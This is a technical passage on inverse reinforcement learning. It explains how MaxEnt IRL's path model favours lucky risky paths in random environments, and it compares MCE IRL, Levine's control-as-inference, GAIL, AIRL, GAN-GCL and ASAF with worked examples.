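If a lottery ticket leaves its buyer 20 points better off one time in a million and 1 point worse off otherwise, buying it loses almost a point on average. The path model gives winning a weight of $10^{-6}\times e^{20}$, or about 485, compared with 1 for not playing and about 0.37 for losing. It therefore predicts that the demonstrator buys the ticket and wins 99.7% of the time.

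No real policy could match that prediction. A policy sets only the action probabilities, which are at most 1, so a path that needs a one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in a million, whatever its return. The path model breaks this limit because it weighs each path separately. But winning and losing tickets come from the same action, so no policy can change the ratio between them.

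On RiskyPath, lucky and unlucky shortcuts are equally likely, whatever the policy. The path model makes the unlucky outcome less likely than the lucky one by a factor of $e^{404}$, because the unlucky path has a return of −400 and the lucky path has a return of 4. The model in effect predicts that a demonstrator who takes the shortcut will land in $s_3$ less than once in $10^{175}$ attempts.

The original form of the model, without chance factors, is even more optimistic in a random environment because it applies no penalty to lucky outcomes. Freire and colleagues credit Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, with the underlying observation that the model gives the demonstrator control over the environment. RiskyPath is a simplified version of an example from that thesis.

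### Two ways to look one step ahead

The error is easier to locate in the formula for a single action. A backup is a rule that computes the value of an action from the values of the states it might lead to. To get the path model's backup, let $\exp V(s)$ be the total weight of every way of continuing from state $s$. The total weight of continuing with action $a$ is then $\exp r(s,a)$ times the weight of what follows, with each next state counted in proportion to its chance. Taking logarithms gives

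$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(s')\big].$$

The MCE IRL backup, here without discounting, is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Both use the same soft maximum over actions, and they agree when only one next state is possible. When several are possible, the first exponentiates their values, averages the results and takes the logarithm, while the second just averages the values.

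Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference. It says that for a curve that bends downwards, such as the logarithm, the curve at the average of some points is at least as high as the average of the curve at those points. Applied to $\exp V(s')$, this means that

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(s')\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

and the two sides are equal only when every possible next state has the same value. The path model therefore never undervalues an uncertain action, and it overvalues any action whose outcomes differ in value. If two equally likely states are worth 2 and 0, their average is 1 and the path model's figure is 1.43. If they are worth 10 and −10, the average is 0 and the path model's figure is 9.31. When the values lie close together, the excess is roughly half their variance, so between two actions with the same average result the model favours the more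 variable one.

For widely separated values, the bad outcome almost disappears from the calculation. Exponentials are never negative, so leaving out every next state but one can only lower the sum. This gives a floor under the value of any action:

$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+V(s')+\log\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for every possible } s'.$$

On RiskyPath, the lower bound for the shortcut is $V(s_2)-\log 2$, which does not include the reward of $s_3$. In the following table, each sequence of states is counted once, and only the reward for a step in $s_3$ varies. The direct safe route is worth 3 throughout.

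| Reward per step in $s_3$ | Shortcut, average of outcomes | Shortcut, path model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.000 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.325 |
| −1 | 0 | 3.307 |
| −100 | −198 | 3.307 |
| −1,000,000 | −1,999,998 | 3.307 |

Under the path model, raising the penalty for disaster won't stop an agent from taking a dangerous shortcut. Once $s_3$ is a mild dead end with a reward of 0, a larger penalty can lower the shortcut's score by no more than 0.02 points, so the shortcut still beats the safe route.

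Worse odds lower the path model's score for the shortcut, but not by nearly enough. The model ranks the shortcut above the direct safe route whenever the chance of reaching the goal exceeds $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A demonstrator who maximises expected return would prefer the shortcut only if that chance were above 99.75%.

Modelling the demonstrator as more competent makes the problem worse. The usual way is to multiply all rewards by a constant above 1, so that the same difference in return produces a larger difference in probability. Multiplying by 10 lowers the chance of success that the path model requires from 37% to about 1 in 22,000, because the prize grows tenfold while the log-probability penalty stays the same. As the constant grows, the model approaches a planner who assumes the best possible outcome of every action. Shrinking the rewards brings the path model's backup closer to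 the average, but it also makes the demonstrator's choices nearly random. In a choice between the shortcut and the direct safe route, no rescaling brings the shortcut's predicted share below about 34%.

A demonstrator who wants to maximise the average of $\exp R$, rather than of $R$, would rank the options this way. They would prefer the shortcut to the direct safe route because gains raise $\exp R$ enormously, while losses can only lower it from a small positive number towards zero. The path model could fairly describe that demonstrator's choice of action, but it would still get the consequences wrong, because the shortcut leads to $s_3$ half the time whoever takes it. The expert on RiskyPath also isn't such a demonstrator, since it maximises expected return exactly.

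Gleave and Toyer also describe a milder bias in maximum entropy itself. The entropy of a whole trajectory combines the randomness of the demonstrator's actions with the randomness of the environment, so a model that maximises the total adds a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. On RiskyPath, that bonus is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69 points, because the shortcut has two equally likely outcomes. If the rest of the calculation averaged over outcomes correctly, the bonus would make no difference next to an expected loss of 201, but the log-average-exp backup removes that loss.

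### The probabilities on RiskyPath

The papers give no predicted probabilities for the task, but they can be calculated from its rules. In the simplest version, we compare only the direct safe route and the lucky shortcut. The lucky shortcut has a weight of $0.5\times e^4$, or 27.3, and the safe route has a weight of $e^3$, or 20.1, so the path model gives the shortcut a probability of 58%. The unlucky shortcut has a weight of $0.5\times e^{-400}$, which is too small to affect these figures.

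That comparison leaves out demonstrators who wait in $s_1$ before moving on. Including their paths lowers the shortcut's share to 47%. But a trajectory contains actions as well as states, and in $s_2$ and $s_3$ both actions do the same thing. A model that assigns probabilities to full trajectories counts each meaningless choice as a separate path:

| Path | Return | Action sequences | Total weight | Probability |
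|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky shortcut | 4 | 16 | 436.8 | 68.8% |
| Direct safe route | 3 | 8 | 160.7 | 25.3% |
| Safe route, one wait | 2 | 4 | 29.6 | 4.7% |
| Safe route, two waits | 1 | 2 | 5.4 | 0.9% |
| Never leaves $s_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| Unlucky shortcut | −400 | 16 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

The shortcut now gets 69%. Reaching $s_2$ one step sooner gives the agent one more idle choice there, which doubles the number of sequences and exactly cancels the factor of one half for the uncertain transition. This removes the model's only penalty on the shortcut, for a reason unrelated to what the demonstrator wants.

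No policy can make the lucky shortcut happen more than 50% of the time, so 69% can't be a correct forecast of behaviour. An agent that took the shortcut with that probability would have an expected return of about −135, compared with 3 for the expert. These figures use the true rewards, so a learner with this behaviour model could have the exact reward for every state and still produce a policy that ends in disaster in a third of its episodes.

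By contrast, the averaging backup values the shortcut at −195.2 and the safe action at 5.3, including the idle choices. This gap of 200.5 points gives the shortcut a probability of about $10^{-87}$.

A smaller discount factor $\gamma$ makes the path model favour the risky path less, whereas Gleave and Toyer conclude that the model would favour it if $\gamma$ were small enough. With a reward for every step in the goal, the lucky shortcut earns one more reward than the direct safe route, on the first step after the start. If $\gamma$ applies to that reward, the shortcut's advantage shrinks from 1 to $\gamma$, while the log penalty stays at 0.69. If each route is counted once, the model then favours the shortcut only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.69. Gleave and Toyer's qualitative point still holds, because discount factors in practice are usually close to 1.

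### Fitting the model to safe demonstrations

A reward learner has to infer the rewards, here by matching the expert's average visits to each state. The published score for MaxEnt IRL doesn't show whether the method learns a bad reward or only a bad policy. The task is small enough to calculate the answer, at least for a learner that fits the path model exactly. The figures below come from that calculation, not from an experiment.

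The expert visits $s_0$ once, $s_1$ once, $s_2$ three times and $s_3$ never. To match the zero visits to $s_3$, the learner lowers that state's reward until the model predicts almost no visits there. A reward just 3 points below that of $s_1$ reduces the predicted chance of landing in $s_3$ to about one in a million.

What remains is the gap between the rewards of $s_2$ and $s_1$. Let $x$ be the exponential of that gap. The lucky shortcut, with four visits to $s_2$, has a weight of $8x^4$. The four safe paths have weights of $8x^3$, $4x^2$, $2x$ and 2, with three, two, one and no visits. The average is three visits when the paths above three balance the paths below:

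$$8x^4 = 4x^2+2\cdot 2x+3\cdot 2.$$

The solution is $x\approx1.20$, a reward gap of about 0.18. With these rewards, the model gives the shortcut 41%:

| Path | Visits to $s_2$ | Expert | Fitted path model | What its policy would really do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky shortcut | 4 | 0% | 41% | 20% |
| Unlucky shortcut | 0 | 0% | Nearly 0% | 20% |
| Direct safe route | 3 | 100% | 34% | 34% |
| Safe route, one wait | 2 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
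| Safe route, two waits | 1 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Never leaves $s_1$ | 0 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Average visits to $s_2$ | – | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |

The model matches the expert's averages by combining lucky shortcuts, which add visits to the goal, with waiting in $s_1$, which reduces them. The expert never does either. Feature matching guarantees performance only if the learner's policy produces the matched averages, and here it doesn't, because half the shortcuts go wrong. The policy's expected return under the true rewards is about −79, a normalised score of a little under 0.2.

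The learned rewards are good enough to solve the task. An agent that maximises expected return with them goes through $s_1$ as long as the reward of $s_3$ is below the midpoint between the rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the fitted reward is far below it. The failure on RiskyPath therefore comes from the behaviour model, and using the learned rewards in an ordinary planner fixes it.

The table doesn't match the true rewards, though. The true gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is 1, but the learned gap is only 0.18. With the true rewards, the model would predict 3.6 visits to the goal instead of 3, because it assumes the demonstrator can have impossible luck. Training therefore lowers the goal's reward to compensate. This wouldn't matter on RiskyPath, where only the order of the routes counts. But suppose a new version of the task subtracted 1 point for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$. The move would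 still be worthwhile under the true rewards, which give 3 points for three steps in the goal. Under the learned rewards, those steps would give only about 0.55, so the agent would stay in $s_1$.

These figures depend on how the software predicts visits. An implementation could compute action probabilities with the path model's backup and then run the resulting policy through the real transitions. It would correctly predict that half of the shortcuts end in $s_3$ and, because the expert never goes there, lower the reward of $s_3$ at every update. But these reductions have almost no effect because the shortcut's value has a lower bound. The predicted policy also waits in $s_1$ more than the expert does, so the updates keep widening the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$. A wider gap makes the shortcut more likely, with a probability of 69% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. This continues until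 the policy takes the shortcut nearly every time, for a score close to −0.99.

The poor result for MaxEnt IRL fits either procedure. Freire and colleagues say they slightly adapted some of the implementations they used. The imitation library's documentation for its MCE IRL module lists only functions for that method, including a soft Bellman backup, so it doesn't show which procedure the MaxEnt IRL runs followed.

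### When the reward itself comes out wrong

RiskyPath is an easy test of the learned reward in one respect, because its expert never gambles, while a sensible demonstrator sometimes does. Suppose the ice on the pond breaks only 5% of the time. Crossing then has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, compared with 6 for walking through the woods, so a walker who maximises expected return crosses every time and falls in on one trip in twenty.

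A path model with a separate reward for each ending predicts that the share of crossings that end in the water is

$$\frac{0.05\,e^{r_{\text{wet}}}}{0.05\,e^{r_{\text{wet}}}+0.95\,e^{r_{\text{dry}}}}.$$

With enough demonstrations, the observed share is 5%, and the formula gives 5% only if $r_{\text{wet}}=r_{\text{dry}}$. The learner therefore infers that falling through the ice is exactly as good as arriving dry. The model treats the outcome as the walker's choice, so if she disliked the water, it would predict fewer falls than the 5% that chance alone produces.

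The same thing happens with any action whose results appear in the data at their natural frequencies. The path model can reproduce those frequencies only by giving all the possible next states equal value. An ordinary planner can't fix this, because the error is in the reward. An agent with that reward would have no reason to avoid crossing in a thaw, when the ice breaks half the time.

How large this error would be in a real learner depends on the form of its reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and other demonstrations show people avoiding cold water when they have an alternative that is sure to keep them dry, the learner can't set the value of the wet ending freely, and the fit would be a compromise between the two kinds of evidence. But the bias is always in the same direction, because whenever a careful demonstrator takes a reasonable risk and has an accident, the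 model counts that as evidence that the accident wasn't so bad.

### The same optimism in control as inference

The path formula also appears in research on how an agent should act when it already knows the reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews an approach that turns planning into a question about evidence. It adds to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which stands for whether that step was optimal, with

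$$p(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp r(s_t,a_t).$$

The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it probably took. This approach is attractive because it turns planning into an inference problem, so researchers can apply the many approximate methods that statisticians have developed.

The formula gives a probability only if no reward is positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward ensures this without changing the result. On RiskyPath, subtracting 1 per step makes the return −1 for the lucky shortcut and −2 for the direct safe route. The chance that all five steps count as optimal is then $e^{-1}$, or 37%, after a lucky shortcut, and $e^{-2}$, or 14%, after the safe route. An agent that takes the shortcut gets lucky half the time, so its overall chance is 18%. Given that all five steps count as optimal, the shortcut is therefore the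 more likely of these two routes, again with a probability of 58%.

This is a sound conclusion about the past. A large share of people who arrive early will have gambled, just as most people who became rich overnight bought lottery tickets or something like them. But the conclusion is a poor guide to action because the sample leaves out the people who gambled and lost. Levine derives the same log-average-exp backup from this setup and warns that an agent who follows it may take extreme risks whenever there is some chance of a high reward.

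He locates the cause in what the agent conditions on. Assuming that every step was optimal changes the probabilities of actions, as intended, but it also changes the probabilities of transitions. The method replaces $p(s'\mid s,a)$ with $p(s'\mid s,a,\mathcal{O}_{1:T})$, the chance of each next state given that the whole episode went well. Levine describes this as letting the agent control the dynamics as well as its own actions, at a price for departing from the real ones. The price is the log cost in another form:

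$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\exp V(s')\big]=\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V(s')\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Here $q$ is any substitute for the real transition probabilities $p$, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. On RiskyPath, almost every shortcut leads to $s_2$ under the best substitute. Its divergence from an even chance is $\log 2$, so the agent avoids a loss of 400 points in exchange for a penalty of about 0.69.

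Levine's remedy is to forbid the substitution. The planner may choose any policy, but it has to use the real probabilities for the starting state and the transitions. Among the path distributions that a policy can produce under that restriction, it looks for the one closest to the optimistic distribution, again measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The transition probabilities then cancel, and the planner maximises

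$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

the expected return plus the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of its action choices. Working backwards from the last step gives the averaging backup, $Q=r+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. On RiskyPath this is the version that puts the shortcut at $10^{-87}$.

Finding the closest match within a restricted family is called structured variational inference, so the remedy stays within the general framework. By Jensen's inequality, the corrected objective is a lower bound on the log probability that everything goes well, while the uncorrected method works with that probability directly. Part of the gap between the two is the value of controlling luck, which the agent can't do. Closing the gap, as statisticians usually try to do with such bounds, would therefore bring the risk-seeking back.

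Levine calls the correction "a bit unsatisfying". Exact inference gives the right policy when transitions are deterministic, but when they are uncertain, the planner has to give up exact inference and impose a restriction based on what an agent can and can't control. However, the correction lets an agent that learns by trial and error estimate the objective from experience alone, because it removes the logarithms of the transition probabilities, which such an agent usually doesn't know.

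Levine's correction assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed facts about the environment, even when the agent has to learn from samples. But an agent may also be uncertain about what those probabilities are. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which treats Levine's tutorial as a key reference, addresses this problem with K-learning, a modified version of the framework, for learning to control an unknown system. On RiskyPath, the odds of the shortcut are known, so the agent only needs to average over the two outcomes to avoid it.

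## How learners that condition on the current state avoid the gamble

MCE IRL builds this averaging into its model of the demonstrator. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) kept MaxEnt IRL's approach of matching the demonstrated feature counts and otherwise assuming as little as possible. They changed the kind of entropy that the learner maximises, so that it predicts each action using only what the demonstrator knew at that moment. Ziebart's thesis of the same year is the usual reference for the method.

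### From path entropy to causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues came close earlier, in their 2009 review of the taxi work. They called the 2008 treatment of chance approximate and proposed an exact one. They defined an "uncontrolled" distribution, in which a path's probability is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities. Among the distributions that match the feature counts, they then looked for the one with the highest entropy relative to the uncontrolled distribution.

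If the learner may choose any distribution over paths, the solution is the path formula with the chance factors multiplied in. The 2009 paper doesn't state the restriction that Levine later used, to distributions that some policy could produce, but its formula averages over next states as though the restriction applied:

$$Z(s)=\sum_a \exp\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,Z(s')\Big).$$

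A logarithm is probably missing before the last $Z$. As printed, the formula doesn't reduce to the 2008 version even when every transition is certain. Replacing that $Z$ with $\log Z(s')$ gives the MCE IRL backup.

The 2010 paper makes the restriction explicit. It borrows a tool from information theory, where researchers had used it to analyse communication channels with feedback. The probability of the actions, causally conditioned on the states, is

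$$P(A\,\|\,S)=\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t-1}).$$

Each action depends only on the states up to the present. Ordinary conditional probability, $P(A\mid S)$, would let each action depend on the whole sequence of states, including those that come later. Causal entropy is the expected value of $-\log P(A\,\|\,S)$. In an MDP without discounting, this is

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

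Suppose a demonstrator on RiskyPath chooses between the safe action and the shortcut with equal probability in $s_0$. For this first step alone, the causal entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The ordinary conditional entropy is zero, because anyone who sees the next state can tell which action was taken. The entropy of actions and states together is 1.04, because the shortcut, taken half the time, leads to one of two equally likely states.

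Gleave and Toyer derive the general relation. With a certain starting state and no discounting, it is

$$H(S,A)=H(A\,\|\,S)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The last term is the bonus for uncertain transitions. With no information about the rewards, a learner that maximised $H(S,A)$ over this first step would make $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ equally likely, so it would predict the shortcut two thirds of the time. Causal entropy is highest when the two actions are equally likely, whatever states they lead to.

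Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that, among predictors that see the states one at a time, the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest log loss in the worst case that fits the data. According to the paper, a model that maximises another kind of entropy and then averages out the future states has no such guarantee.

### One update of the algorithm

The learner starts with a guess at the reward weights and repeats three steps. The first is a backward pass, which applies the averaging backup from the last step of the episode to the start and turns the values into action probabilities. The second is a forward pass, which runs that policy through the real transition probabilities and adds up how often it visits each state. Writing $D_t(s,a)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$, the rule is

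$$D_{t+1}(s',a')=\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid s')\sum_{s,a}D_t(s,a)\,\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a).$$

The third step adjusts the weights as in MaxEnt IRL, by the demonstrated counts minus the predicted ones.

If each state in RiskyPath has its own weight and all the weights start at zero, the policy before the first update is random. It therefore takes the shortcut half the time and spends an average of one step per episode in $s_3$.

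| State | Expert's visits | Predicted visits | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | 1 | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| $s_2$ | 3 | 2.06 | +0.94 |
| $s_3$ | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

If the learner applies these changes in full, the probability of the shortcut falls from 50% to about 7%. Each point taken off the reward of $s_3$ lowers the shortcut's value by two points, because half of all shortcuts spend four steps there. Under the path model, the same penalty soon stops having an effect.

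Later updates push in the same direction. The path model could match the expert's counts with a mixture of lucky shortcuts and waiting, but MCE IRL can't, because its shortcuts go wrong as often as real ones. Only the expert's own policy never visits $s_3$ and visits $s_2$ three times. A soft policy reaches it only in the limit, so the gaps between the learned rewards keep growing as long as training continues. The 2010 proof avoids this case by assuming that the model gives every action some probability, and the paper notes that matching the counts to within a small tolerance restores the result.

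### Whole demonstrations, averaged outcomes

Like MaxEnt IRL, MCE IRL fits whole demonstrations, using feature counts totalled over full episodes. Gleave and Toyer show that, with a linear reward and enough data, matching these counts is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the complete demonstrated trajectories most likely. MCE IRL therefore avoids the gamble by averaging over chance outcomes, not by using a shorter unit of data.

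Multiplying the action probabilities along a path shows where the two models differ. Each action has probability $\exp(Q-V)$, and $Q$ contains the average value of the next states. Without discounting, and from a certain starting state, the product is

$$p(\tau)=\prod_t\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(R(\tau)-V(s_0)-\sum_t L_t\Big),$$
$$L_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

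$L_t$ measures the luck in a transition, which is how much better the actual next state is than the average one. If every transition is certain, $L_t$ is always zero and the model reduces to $\exp R(\tau)$ divided by a constant, which is MaxEnt IRL. On RiskyPath with the true rewards, landing in $s_2$ after the shortcut is worth 202 points more than the average outcome, and landing in $s_3$ is worth 202 points less. Subtracting the luck changes both returns, 4 and −400, to −198. The model no longer scores the lucky path above the unlucky one, and it compares both with the safe route at their true average.

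Luck in a small set of demonstrations can still mislead the learner. The walker on the pond crosses whenever the ice has only a 5% chance of breaking. In twenty crossings, there is a 36% chance that she never falls in. If that happens, and the learner tries to match the observed count of zero falls, no policy that crosses as often as she does can achieve it. Every update then lowers the reward for falling in, although her luck is no evidence of how much she dislikes cold water. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point to a solution, which is to compute the demonstrated counts from her observed actions and the known transition probabilities instead of from the observed outcomes.

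The best direct comparison with the older model, from 2008, comes from a simulated chase. Three agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. An attempted move succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. Ziebart and colleagues generated six versions of the chase, trained both models on five 40-step trajectories from each, and tested them on a sixth trajectory. MCE IRL predicted the agents' actions consistently better than the older model, which averages out the future states. The test is small and the agents are artificial, but it includes frequent failed actions, which the taxi data never did. It compared predictions of behaviour, so it doesn't show which model would have inferred the better reward.

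The same paper has a helicopter experiment with random disturbances and clumsy demonstrations of hovering. A controller trained on the MCE IRL reward did at least as well as the demonstrations, while maximum margin planning did badly. The comparison didn't include the path model, so it provides evidence about imperfect demonstrators but not about gambles.

### Avoiding the shortcut by imitation

Behavioural cloning and MCE IRL both maximise the summed log probability of the demonstrated actions, each given its state. MCE IRL does so by making the demonstrations as likely as possible, which is equivalent because the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward. It considers only policies that some reward would explain, while cloning can use any policy. Neither method gives an action extra credit because it turned out well. On RiskyPath, that is enough for cloning to copy the safe action,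 though it would copy a reckless one just as readily if the demonstrations contained it.

GAIL works by occupancy matching. It looks for a policy that visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does:

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, scaled to add up to 1, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is a measure of difference that is zero only when the two match. An occupancy measure fixes the policy in every state that it covers, since the probability of an action is that pair's share of the visits to its state. A perfect match therefore means the expert's behaviour.

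On RiskyPath, the expert spends 20% of its steps in $s_0$, 20% in $s_1$ and 60% in $s_2$. A learner that always takes the shortcut spends 20% in $s_0$, 40% in $s_2$ and 40% in $s_3$. GAIL measures the learner's visits by running it in the real environment, so they include the shortcuts that end in $s_3$ as well as those that reach $s_2$. The classifier soon associates the shortcut and $s_3$ with the learner, their scores fall, and the policy moves to the safe route. The comparison-based learner also trains its policy on real episodes, in which half of the shortcuts end in $s_3$.

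GAIL does not need to estimate how dangerous $s_3$ is to avoid the risky path. If RiskyPath had a second, equally good safe route that the expert happened never to use, GAIL's classifier would also learn to associate that route with the learner, and the policy would avoid it too. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that once the learner matches the expert, the best possible classifier outputs one half for every pair they visit. The classifier is therefore no use as a reward afterwards.

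MCE IRL would also treat an unused route with suspicion if the route had its own weight. But it can learn the price of a disaster from a demonstrator who sometimes takes a risk. Suppose the walker knows how likely the ice is to break each morning. She crosses when the chance is 5% and goes round when it is 10%. If the learner already has the values of arriving dry (10) and going round (6), and $w$ is the unknown reward for falling in, her choices imply

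$$0.95\times 10+0.05\,w>6,\qquad 0.9\times 10+0.1\,w<6.$$

So $w$ lies between −70 and −30, and the true value is −50. MCE IRL would give a range with less sharp bounds, because it allows for mistakes, but the estimate would still apply on a morning with a 7% chance of breaking. A classifier of state-action pairs can reproduce her behaviour on those mornings by learning only that she crosses on one kind of ice and not on the other, without estimating how bad it is to fall in.

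### What AIRL learns, and when the proof holds

AIRL was designed to recover a reward that stays useful when the environment changes. It trains its policy on the score $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The expected sum of this score over real episodes is the expected return under $f$ plus an entropy bonus, so AIRL's policy training correctly averages over the environment's randomness.

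The reward half is less reliable. When training succeeds, $f(s,a)$ equals the log probability that the expert would take action $a$ in state $s$. Used as a reward, it rewards the agent for doing what the expert did. *Learning Robust Rewards* calls this reward heavily entangled with the training environment and tests it by changing the environment after training. In one task, an agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze, and then the walls moved. With rewards for state-action pairs, the agent went back to the old route, which was now blocked. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

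In another task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL learned before the change scored −58.8. The maze and ant results suggest that a learner that avoids the shortcut only because the expert did might do poorly if RiskyPath changed after training.

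To separate the reward from the environment, AIRL can split its score into parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then after successful training $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant. The proof also assumes a technical condition on how the states connect.

The pond example shows why the proof needs deterministic transitions. The ice is equally likely to hold for the expert and the learner, so once one of them has stepped onto it, the outcome doesn't help identify which one it is. A perfect classifier therefore ignores the outcome, but the score can do so only if $h$ is equal for the wet ending and the dry one. AIRL would then assign falling in the same value as arriving dry, which is the mistake that the path model makes. *Learning Robust Rewards* treats $f$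 in a random environment as a one-sample estimate of how good the action is. That would be correct if $h$ were the true value function, but nothing in the classifier's training makes it so.

In a small experiment in the same paper, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant on randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. If the actions in those MDPs had uncertain results, the method did better than its theory guarantees. Such uncertainty hardly matters on RiskyPath, because the expert never takes the one action whose result is uncertain.

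### The case for classifying pairs

GAN-GCL, the whole-trajectory method that preceded AIRL, grew out of guided cost learning. Guided cost learning estimates the path model's predictions by sampling episodes and weighting each one by $\exp R(\tau)/q(\tau)$, where $q$ is the probability of sampling it. Both methods assume that the result of each action is certain. In a random environment, the exponential would give nearly all the weight to lucky episodes.

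*Learning Robust Rewards* raises a different objection, that besides the high variance, a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits. The paper compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, with 50 expert demonstrations each. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
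| GAIL (pairs) | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL (pairs) | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

GAN-GCL did reasonably well on Pendulum, where random actions score −654.5. On Ant it covered about a third of the distance between random actions and the expert, and on Swimmer it barely beat random actions, which score −11.5. Scoring single state-action pairs clearly worked better than scoring whole trajectories in these tests. But the tests were physics simulations in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, so they don't show how either method handles gambles. The AIRL team also wrote the only GAN-GCL implementation tested, because nobody had reported a practical version before.

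The number of examples probably explains much of the gap. Fifty demonstrations give a trajectory classifier fifty positive examples, each long and full of incidental detail, while a pair classifier gets a positive example from every step.

Whole-trajectory classifiers can work when data are plentiful. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow written instructions in BabyAI, a deterministic grid world where the agent sees only the squares in front of it. Some instructions refer to where an object was at the start, such as "pick up a box in front of you", so the last state-action pair doesn't show whether the agent obeyed. Their classifier was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the sequence it reads. It read the full trajectory and gave the agent one reward at the end, partly to avoid a known bias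 in GAIL's per-step rewards.

The basic version, trained on 125,000 to 354,000 demonstrations per task, succeeded on 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9% of episodes in three tasks. Also training the classifier on incomplete trajectories lowered success to 93.6%, 95.3% and 85.0%. With a sixty-fourth of the demonstrations, the basic version succeeded on only 52.3%, 60.4% and 26.9% of episodes, which fits the idea that whole-trajectory classifiers need a lot of data.

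Żołna and colleagues traced much of the remaining trouble to labels, because the classifier learns to mark every trajectory from the agent as a failure, even after the agent has become good at the task. They replaced the instruction on each of the agent's trajectories with a random wrong one, so that the failure label was nearly always correct, and added a second classifier that recognises finished tasks. Success then rose above 99% on all three tasks with the full data, and above 96% with a sixty-fourth of it. The study didn't test a classifier of single pairs, so it shows that scoring whole trajectories can work, but not that it works better.

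The most instructive example for RiskyPath is a method called ASAF. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, built a classifier that compares the probability of a whole trajectory under two policies, a new one $\tilde\pi$ and the learner's current one $\pi_G$. Both policies act in the same environment, so the transition probabilities are the same on both sides and cancel:

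$$D(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\prod_t\pi_G(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Training the classifier to recognise the expert's trajectories turns $\tilde\pi$ into the expert's policy, which the learner then adopts without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Barde and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier recovers the expert's action probabilities along its trajectories, and report results at least competitive with common imitation methods on a range of control tasks.

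ASAF scores complete trajectories but cannot favour a lucky one. MaxEnt IRL weights each path by its return, so two paths that begin with the same gamble can have very different weights. In ASAF, a path's score depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to the actions along it, so the first step of a lucky shortcut contributes exactly as much to the score as the first step of an unlucky one.

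ASAF is less exact when it classifies stretches of a trajectory, or single transitions, instead of whole trajectories. Barde and colleagues offer these versions because full episodes can be very long or differ in length. The shorter versions assume that the state at the start of each stretch is equally likely under the expert and the learner. On RiskyPath, that assumption is false until the learner has stopped taking the shortcut, because the expert never enters $s_3$.

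## The same error in trajectory comparisons and return-conditioned policies

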